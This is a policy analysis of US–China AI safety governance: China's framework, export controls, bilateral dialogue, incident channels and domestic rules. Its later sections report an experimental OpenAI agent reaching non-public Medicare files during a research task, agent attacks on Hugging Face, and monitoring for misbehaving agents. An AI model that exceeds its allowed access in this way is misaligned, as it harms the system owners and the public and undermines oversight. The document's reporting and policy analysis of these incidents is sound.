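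Chinese AI guidance covers much more than content. The main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 and the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, published in 2024 and updated to version 2.0 in September 2025. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use, and those affecting society as a whole. It also proposes grading AI systems by where people use them, how widely they are used, and how intelligent they are.

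The update made "prevent loss of control" a principle of governance and called for more consensus on tackling the problem together. It also warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, in a passage that Zhang and colleagues take from a Carnegie Endowment analysis. The phrase can therefore mean that people can no longer stop an AI system, or that dangerous knowledge reaches people who shouldn't have it, which is a problem of misuse. Negotiators who agree to work on "loss of control" would need to check which meaning they intend.

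Beijing has also added AI to its emergency planning. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and two months later Xi told the Politburo that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response. TC260 followed with guidelines for companies in September 2025. They define ten types of incident and four levels of severity, and adopt the four phases that Chinese law already uses for disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

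The Framework and the guidelines are not binding. That matters less in China than it would in the United States, because Chinese regulators often begin with voluntary standards and later make them binding. But for now, a company can ignore the Framework's advice on loss of control without breaking a rule.

Officials can act quickly without a specific law. In early 2026 many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can operate a user's computer. CNCERT warned that the agent might misread an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies, citing data security. The restrictions therefore also guard against accidents, though much smaller ones than the catastrophes the Framework describes.

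### Testing frontier models

The most detailed Chinese work on catastrophic risk comes from outside the ministries. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, and recommends tests before, during and after development. It also sets two kinds of threshold for dangerous abilities. As a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protection and oversight. If the model crosses a "red line", for example by making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, the developer may have to stop developing or releasing it.

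Some of the recommended biology tests, such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, come from the United States, so researchers in the two countries already share some methods. The laboratory has also run its own suite of frontier tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, examined 15 Chinese code-writing models in 2025 and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often non-experts could get a model to produce complete attack code.

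The companies' own safety practices are harder to assess. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to test their models before and after release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it hasn't published the results. When Concordia AI surveyed 13 Chinese developers, only three had published any risk evaluations. Three Chinese companies also promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. Some signatories outside China hadn't either, bringing the total to eight of 20.

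Zhang and colleagues propose making such commitments compulsory. Each frontier developer would write a safety policy naming several dangerous abilities that its current model lacks, the tests that would detect them and the precautions it would take if they appeared. A developer might promise to restrict access to any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The policy would be part of the emergency system's prevention phase, and the regular tests would be part of its monitoring phase. Regulators would register a model only after its developer had a policy and the model had passed tests for catastrophic risk.

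The proposal's main advantage is that regulators could add tests to the existing registration system rather than create a new authority. But registration comes just before public release, which may be too late if a model escapes control during training. Regular tests throughout development would help if companies run them honestly. Zhang and colleagues concede that developers might underreport problems and that tests miss dangers nobody has foreseen. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause unsafe development, which they see as a reason to put such policies into law.

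### What China keeps from other countries

The newest Chinese rules that single out frontier models concern exports. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The additions were still a draft in mid-November, but a requirement that exporters register any transfer of the listed technologies took effect immediately.

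The licence requirement would cover a large model's core technology, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three tests. The first is training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The second is at least two trillion parameters. The third is a world top-ten ranking on performance, safety, usage or some other measure. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that four released Chinese models pass the second test, but none is thought to have passed the first, since the largest used about a fifth of the required calculations. The third test is vague enough to cover many more models.

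Foreigners could still use a Chinese model over the internet, because the weights would stay on Chinese servers. A company would need a licence to give the weights to a foreign customer. The system has not stopped releases so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered, then published models and licensed them abroad within a week of the announcement, according to a state broadcaster quoted in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

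The Commerce Ministry said the controls would prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). That explanation fits the proposed ban on exporting tools that write malicious code, which would protect people everywhere if it worked. It fits the controls on chip designs and computing clusters much less well. ChinaTalk thinks those controls are mainly meant to protect intellectual property, and quotes Xi's 2020 remark that such protection bears on national security.

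Beijing wants to prevent takeovers like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the deal in December 2025, but Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse it after a security review. Under the new system, putting Chinese technology under a foreign owner already requires registration, and similar sales would need an export licence once the catalogue takes effect.

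Minerals are China's strongest means of pressure. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years Beijing has mostly used the catalogue to control methods of processing rare earths and making magnets and battery materials, where China dominates world production. Separate controls cover strategic minerals themselves, and in June 2026 the Commerce Ministry published a notice on how it handles public reports of violations (MOFCOM (2026)). Chipmakers and data centres need these materials, so Beijing can answer a chip restriction with a mineral restriction, though neither makes an AI system safer.

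In September 2025, Beijing also reportedly banned companies from buying one of Nvidia's chips, on the grounds that Chinese chips were as good. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* questions this justification because Chinese manufacturers lacked enough high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need. It suggests that Beijing was instead bargaining for a better American chip. Beijing may want both to end its dependence on Nvidia and to buy Nvidia's best chips in the meantime.

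| Chinese measure | Kind | Binding? | Does it address accidents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and deep synthesis rules, 2022–2023 | Information control | Yes | No |
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Information control and safeguard | Yes | Partly, through reliability tests |
| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Safeguard | Yes, in general terms | Partly |
| Human-like AI rules, July 2026 | Information control and safeguard | Yes | Partly; they address harm to users |
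| Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Safeguard | No | Yes, including loss of control in the Framework |
| Registration of AI technology exports, October 2026 | Access restriction | Yes | No |
| Proposed bans and licences for AI exports | Access restriction | Still a draft in mid-November 2026 | No, though some target misuse |
| Mineral export controls | Access restriction | Yes | No |

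### Beijing's case

Chinese officials see American export controls as containment. The controls restrict advanced chips regardless of their intended use, so they hold back a Chinese hospital's research as well as a weapons programme. In April 2026 the Foreign Ministry told Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). Chen warned more broadly in September that countries with an advantage in AI may invoke national security to impose controls and monopolise technical standards.

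This grievance is stronger if development is itself part of security. A country with weak AI may be unable to defend its networks against models like Mythos, and it will have less money for everything else a state must protect. Bessent reasons in much the same way when he says American laboratories have to keep their lead. Beijing is trying to spread AI through industry, government and daily life under its "AI Plus" programme, which *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes as a national strategy. A general slowdown would delay that programme as well as the next frontier model.

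The dispute over a slowdown became public on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development worldwide. He also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, and wrote that a Chinese lead would put the world in grave danger. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". That same month, the Commerce Ministry responded to American complaints about distillation by saying that the practice was common and accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly.

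Beijing would understandably distrust such an offer. Suppose Chinese laboratories are eight months behind American companies, and both countries stop training larger models for a year. At the end of the year, the Chinese laboratories are still eight months behind and still can't buy the best chips, and they have lost a year in which they might have caught up.

That is a good argument against a slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place, but it doesn't rule out a slowdown on other terms. Amodei wrote that a global slowdown would require cooperation with China, which gives Beijing something to bargain with. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Being behind also doesn't protect China from its own accidents. At the same summit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility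 to keep AI under human control.

Open-weight models give Beijing a way to win partners while it is behind in AI. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, compares this with Mao Zedong's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside". In his account, free models and low prices attract developers in poorer countries first, and Chinese influence grows from there. He also recommends subsidies and diplomatic pressure. Di doesn't speak for the government, but the approach suits its message to developing countries. On 9 September, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning denied that China was "pulling up the ladder" and said it provided developing countries with affordable technology (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026)).

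Openness can also help defenders. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff had tried to use closed American models against an attack by OpenAI's agents that summer. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so his staff used an open Chinese model. But criminals can download the same model and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall it. TC260's Framework acknowledges that people may misuse open-source models.

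The draft export rules offer little protection against the misuse of powerful models. A company would need a licence to sell a powerful model's weights to one foreign customer, but it could automatically get a licence to publish them for everyone. A government worried mainly about misuse would be stricter about publication. The automatic licence makes more sense if Beijing wants the world to build on Chinese models while the companies and their unpublished methods stay in China.

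## Have the two governments been able to cooperate while restricting each other?

So far, export controls have not ended the talks between Washington and Beijing on AI's dangers, but neither government has had to give up much to keep talking. In 2024 they issued a statement on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they promised to hold regular discussions and set up an incident channel. By early December it was still unclear whether they had kept either promise.

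### Geneva and Peru, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, a month after Washington widened its chip controls. Xi seemed serious about creating an emergency line for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The meeting led to talks between officials from both countries in Geneva in May 2024.

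The Geneva meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments still met despite the chip controls, but discussing the controls took up time the Americans had wanted to spend on safety.

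In November 2024, at a summit in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* gives this version, while the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes the systems that detect an attack and carry orders. The narrower wording would still allow an AI system to warn a president of incoming missiles, as long as the president decided how to respond.

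Sullivan thought the agreement showed that the two countries "could actually do something on AI". Weeks later, the Biden administration expanded its restrictions on chip technology, and Beijing restricted exports of critical minerals to the United States. Most observers saw the mineral restrictions as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). But neither government publicly withdrew the nuclear statement.

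The dialogue lapsed after Donald Trump took office in January 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue it but that they didn't seem very interested. He is not a neutral witness, but his account fits the long gap that followed. The longest break in the talks therefore seems to have resulted from a change of government in Washington rather than a dispute over chips.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

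The Trump administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic revealed Mythos. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the model had alarmed both governments, because people in industry and government thought it could break into banks, health systems and government databases. Just before Trump travelled to Beijing in May, a senior American official said the White House wanted a line of communication on AI like those it had with China in other fields, but couldn't yet say how formal it would be. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, said American policymakers offered almost no support for formal talks with China on governing AI.

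The agreement the presidents then reached in Beijing is rather vague. They decided to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, in the South China Morning Post. But the Hindustan Times' account of the White House fact sheet, *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement*, covers aircraft, beef, poultry, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but not AI. Washington seems to have left the AI agreement out of its main written summary.

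Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That gives the United States a national security reason to take part, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

### The September agreement

The two governments held the first session of the new dialogue in New York in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side, according to CCTV's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The session took place during the eighth round of trade negotiations between the two countries, and China's Commerce Ministry described it as part of the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

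This arrangement is convenient because the trade negotiators already meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But the same people now discuss runaway AI and argue about tariffs, so a bad trade dispute could interrupt the AI talks, or one side could offer a promise on AI in return for a tariff cut. Bessent is also involved in both the talks and the restrictions, since his department helped write the November chip rule.

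The two governments published separate accounts of the Washington summit. The White House released a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

| | White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
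|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | No mention of such an agreement |

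The two texts are almost identical apart from their terminology. Both governments promised the same talks and the same channel at about the same time.

According to the White House, Xi accepted Trump's preferred term, "superintelligence" (SI), but Chinese officials were still using "AI" in November. Xi may have agreed only that the Americans could use their own word, or the White House may have overstated what he said. The term is unlikely to narrow what the channel covers, because Trump uses it for AI in general. But researchers usually reserve it for systems far beyond human ability, and if officials read "SI incidents" that way, the channel wouldn't cover the OpenAI agents that broke into websites in the summer.

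A more serious problem is that neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which events would be serious enough for a notice, or what a notice would contain.

The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum might help in an AI accident, though it isn't an AI measure. For example, if an American company's AI agents disabled a Chinese power station, Chinese commanders would want to know quickly whether the Pentagon was behind it.

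### From Washington to Shenzhen

On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would next meet, and Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 6 November He Lifeng spoke by video with Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China protested recent US economic restrictions, and both sides agreed to keep using the consultation mechanism (China National Radio's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026)).

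In New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda. He expected the two sides to discuss model testing and how to keep human judgment "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. However, China's public summary didn't list testing or human authority, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent's account therefore describes the agenda Washington expected, and Beijing may have had a different one.

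Six days later the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access to chips. The United States had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. When a reporter asked whether the agreement would affect the coming summit, Mao criticised "closed and exclusive" circles and said that AI was the common wealth of humanity, but she added that the two sides were in contact about the summit (China News Service's *关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026)).

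### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). China's official account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control, but it doesn't attribute any remark on AI to Trump or mention military decisions.

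Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", AsiaOne reported. In the same sentence, he said SI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that nobody should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

These versions set different rules. If a general approves an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the last version permits it because a human launched the operation. The first version probably doesn't, because no human took part in choosing the targets. Centrum.cz also asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how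 anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement, which applied only to nuclear weapons, but it is weaker because neither side has written it down. Bessent may well be reporting accurately what the presidents told each other, but a commander who wanted to use a more autonomous system would have no text to consult. Commanders may be tempted to use such systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

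Even less evidence supports the reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relies on an NBC interview with Trump. It quotes him as saying that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails" and that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition". Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted AI rules for safety and would work together on reasonable ones, according to Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*.

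Xinhua's readout doesn't mention guardrails or joint rules. The Chinese embassy in Washington spoke only of communication, preventing risks and human control. VOA reported that Trump said during the same trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The guardrails are probably best treated as an idea Trump said he and Xi both liked, rather than an agreement either government could keep or break, because the two governments hadn't discussed what the guardrails would be.

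### Did the dialogue meet in November, and does the channel work?

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date for the next round of the dialogue. By early December there was no public confirmation that it had taken place. The negotiators may have met quietly or postponed the session, or the newspaper may have had the wrong date. Officials could also count the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But the presidents touched on AI there for part of an hour, which is a poor substitute for a meeting of people who know how each country tests its models.

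Neither government has announced that the incident channel is open. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the public statements didn't specify who would staff it, what would count as an incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

The channel also depends on rules inside each country, because a government can't warn others about an accident it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their major AI companies report serious incidents. The current basis for such a requirement is weak, since the White House Accord is voluntary and China's guidelines on AI emergencies aren't binding.

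The break-in by OpenAI's agents is a realistic test case. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined a similar one involving sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He said it was unclear how one government would assure the other that the break-in wasn't a deliberate attack. Until the channel has staff and an agreed threshold, officials would have to improvise in such a case.

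### Have restrictions stopped talks?

The table compares the main restrictions with what happened to the AI talks afterwards.

| Restriction | What happened to the AI talks |
|---|---|
| October 2023: Washington widens its chip controls | Biden and Xi discuss AI the next month. In Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials turn the conversation to the controls. |
| December 2024: Washington expands its restrictions on chip technology and Beijing restricts minerals | The dialogue lapses under Trump, apparently because his administration isn't interested. |
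| October 2026: Beijing proposes controls on AI exports and starts registering transfers | Both governments continue preparing for Shenzhen. |
| November 2026: Washington restricts remote access to chips | Trump and Xi discuss AI three days later. |

None of these measures clearly ended the talks. This is encouraging, but there are only four cases, and the talks have required little of either side. We don't know whether Beijing would let American inspectors into a laboratory a week after a new chip rule.

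China's wider response to the November rule is more informative, because Beijing had something to lose by holding back. The Foreign Ministry had warned that it could take countermeasures (BOL News, *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*). Instead, Chinese officials hosted the first talks of a joint working group on farm trade on 23 and 24 November (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). On the second day, the Commerce Ministry passed up an obvious way to retaliate by extending its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

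The extension is short, though, running only until 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that this roughly matches the end of the tariff truce, and that China's general licensing requirements and its ban on sales to the American military remain. Beijing seems to be keeping the minerals as a bargaining tool. Negotiations became harder on 25 November, when Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its major trading partners, including 20% on China. China's Commerce Ministry called for dialogue but reserved the right to respond.

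### Have talks changed a restriction?

Trade talks have led to the easing of some restrictions. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Beijing suspended several of its mineral controls for a year. The AI safety talks have produced no comparable result. The largest relaxation of American chip policy was the January 2026 decision to consider licences for Nvidia's H200. It can't have resulted from talks on AI safety, because the AI dialogue had lapsed by then and the Mythos scare was still months away.

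American policy has become more restrictive since the dialogue resumed. Xi asked for looser chip controls in September, but Washington tightened them in November. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line". He also argued that competition had nothing to do with the agreement on military decisions.

Keeping export controls separate from AI safety probably makes it easier for Washington to talk. An American official who supports strict chip controls can accept an incident channel because it requires no concession on chips. The arrangement is less attractive to Beijing. Its delegates raised export controls in Geneva because they were the part of American AI policy that hurt China most, and a safety dialogue that leaves them out deals mainly with American concerns.

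That may not matter for an incident notice, which would help both countries whatever happens to chip sales. But it would matter if the two sides discussed limits on training powerful models, because Beijing has good reason to reject a slowdown that leaves the chip controls in place.

### How much more can the relationship bear?

Chris McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, he said the United States has an advantage in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in dialogue because it could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other.

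Other analysts see a basis for further cooperation. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggested starting with how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the Washington summit ended, argues that the two capitals should get used to talking before a crisis forces them to. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the summit's new working groups could keep disputes from escalating, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

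The two camps agree on some points and disagree mainly about whether small steps toward cooperation lead to larger ones. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects limited exchanges of technical information to be possible, but told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

So far there is little evidence that early talks lead to lasting cooperation. The 2024 statement may have made it easier for Trump and Xi to discuss a broader rule on military AI, and each side now has a senior official in charge of the dialogue. But the Geneva and Peru meetings didn't establish regular talks that could survive a change of president. The talks resumed because a new model, Mythos, frightened both governments. McGuire's view therefore fits the last two years somewhat better, although the response to Mythos also showed that the limit on cooperation can change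 quickly, and a serious accident could change it again.

Chan also said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more room to approve discussions with China, which complicates McGuire's argument. If so, a Chinese breakthrough might make Washington less willing to talk just as the risks were growing. Or it might persuade American officials that they could no longer manage those risks alone, as Mythos seems to have done.

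The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. Trade will probably dominate the meeting, because the tariff truce expires on 10 January and the two governments still have to settle the tariff cuts they proposed in September. They have not announced AI as an agenda item. If the presidents do discuss it, they could make useful progress without a broad agreement, for instance by naming the people who will answer the incident channel or by putting the understanding on military decisions in writing.

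## Which AI risks can a country reduce by its own rules?

If the talks between Washington and Beijing produce little, each government will have to rely on its own laws. Good laws could do a lot to prevent the theft of AI models, and they would hinder terrorists and criminals. They would do less to stop AI agents from breaking into foreign computer systems, and least to prevent loss of control and military escalation, because those dangers depend heavily on what other countries do.

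A national rule can be well worth having and still be no substitute for international cooperation if it leaves a lot of danger that only another country could remove.

### Weakest links and best shots

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public goods differ in how people's efforts combine. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall beside his own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so whoever built it determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer called this a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, only the most successful effort counts, as when several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit saves the island.

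Scott Barrett applied these ideas to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because no country could safely stop vaccinating until every country had eliminated the disease. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one country with the right rockets could do it for everyone. That country would have every reason to do it to protect itself, so a treaty is often unnecessary for best-shot goods. Weakest-link goods require every country to take part, but this also gives careful countries a reason to help careless ones.

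Suppose three countries each have an AI model that could help a novice make a pathogen, and the models' safeguards block 99%, 99% and 60% of dangerous requests. A terrorist who can use all three will choose the third country's model. Raising the first country's figure to 99.9%, even at great expense, would hardly change the terrorist's chances, but raising the third country's figure to 99% would make everyone much safer. A vaccine against the pathogen would be a best-shot good, since the world needs only one country to invent it.

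Accidents differ from terrorism because nobody chooses where they happen. The imaginary countries A and B from earlier each have a laboratory with a 10% chance of a serious accident. If the two chances are independent, there is a 19% chance of at least one accident. If A cuts its chance to 1% and B does nothing, the total falls to about 11%. If both cut their chance to 1%, it falls to about 2%. A's rule alone therefore achieves nearly half of the reduction that both countries could achieve together, and it benefits B's people too. But almost all the remaining danger comes from B's laboratory, where A's laws don't apply.

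### Criminal and terrorist misuse

A government can require developers to block dangerous requests and to find out who is using their most powerful models. When a company runs a model on its own servers, these precautions also cover foreign users, so they help other countries. Governments can also regulate laboratories and protect their own hospitals and power grids, which helps whichever model an attacker has used.

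An open-weight release abroad can undo much of the protection a country's own rules provide, because the developer can't recall the model. A committee of British MPs listed this problem among ten gaps in the United Kingdom's safeguards, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee recommended both a British law and an international convention, so it evidently didn't expect the law alone to be enough.

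How much an open-weight release weakens a country's safeguards depends on what the model can do. If the best open-weight models are a year behind the best closed ones, safeguards on the closed models keep the newest dangerous abilities away from most criminals for about a year. Defenders can use that time, but without cooperation from the countries where the open models come from, they can't stop criminals from getting those abilities afterward.

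One team's discovery of a software flaw can protect every country that installs the repair, without any treaty, which makes national action on cyber defence more effective. In October, security researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australian agencies took several government websites down and urgently repaired them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Countries have to make such repairs quickly. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a newly detected flaw and now take about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare hack*. Biological defence is slower than cyber defence because a country can't protect its whole population as quickly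 as it can repair software.

### Theft of model weights

National rules come closest to replacing cooperation when the risk is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and remove its safeguards. The developer loses an expensive asset and its government loses part of a technological lead, so both have selfish reasons to pay for good security. The government can also take most of the necessary measures domestically, by setting security standards, inspecting data centres and requiring companies to vet their staff.

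A rival government would add little to a country's efforts to protect its AI developers from theft, because the rival's spies are among the most likely thieves. A promise not to steal would be very hard to check, and no sensible developer would relax its security because of one. Mistrust, which makes most kinds of cooperation harder, gives each country another reason to protect itself.

Some risk still depends on the least secure laboratory. Suppose five laboratories have models of similar ability, and four have excellent security. A criminal gang will go after the fifth. If all five are in one country, a law can bring them up to the same standard, which voluntary promises may not do, but it can't do this for a laboratory abroad. The United States therefore has an interest in Chinese laboratories having good security, even if American intelligence agencies would sometimes prefer it to be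 weak. If someone publishes a comparable model, criminals can use that instead of stealing one.

National rules could largely handle the risk of theft, but governments have not yet written them. The US government has not fully used its advantage in this area, since the November chip rule dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's security conditions.

### Agents that cross borders

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. On 18 June, an agent built on this model reached non-public files in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records, according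 to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor.

The delay in reporting the breach was more serious. OpenAI discovered the breach in August, while checking old training runs for incidents like July's attack on Hugging Face, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred.

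Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents released to the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after it had gone unnoticed for up to 55 days. OpenAI then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first looked at the email the following afternoon. They took the portal offline on 15 September, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

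A legal duty to report breaches would have shortened Australia's wait, but most of the delay would have remained because OpenAI couldn't report the breach until it noticed it. If a law had given the company three days from discovery, Australia would have waited at most 58 days instead of 84. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had been trying to come up with its own standard for disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that both companies said they would welcome a legal duty, and that no American system generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

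A duty to monitor training would have made the biggest difference. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this system allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. A similar alarm in June might have cut the wait from 84 days to two. This is only one case, based on the company's own account, and the alarm evidently didn't prevent the later hack. But it suggests that governments should require companies to look for incidents as well as report them.

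Searching for AI incidents after the fact is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for misbehaving agents, using about 7,000 processors. A law that covers only known incidents would reward a competitor that saved this money by not searching and so found no incidents.

The United States is best placed to require monitoring because OpenAI is an American company, but the rule would have to cover internal models. China's registration system would not have caught this breach because it only requires registration before a service opens to the public.

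Australia has some power of its own because OpenAI wants to do business there. The company has agreed to be a main buyer of computing power from large data centres that are still awaiting clearance. On 10 November the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It also accepted a recommendation to consider making it a crime for anyone not to take reasonable steps to prevent their own model from causing harm.

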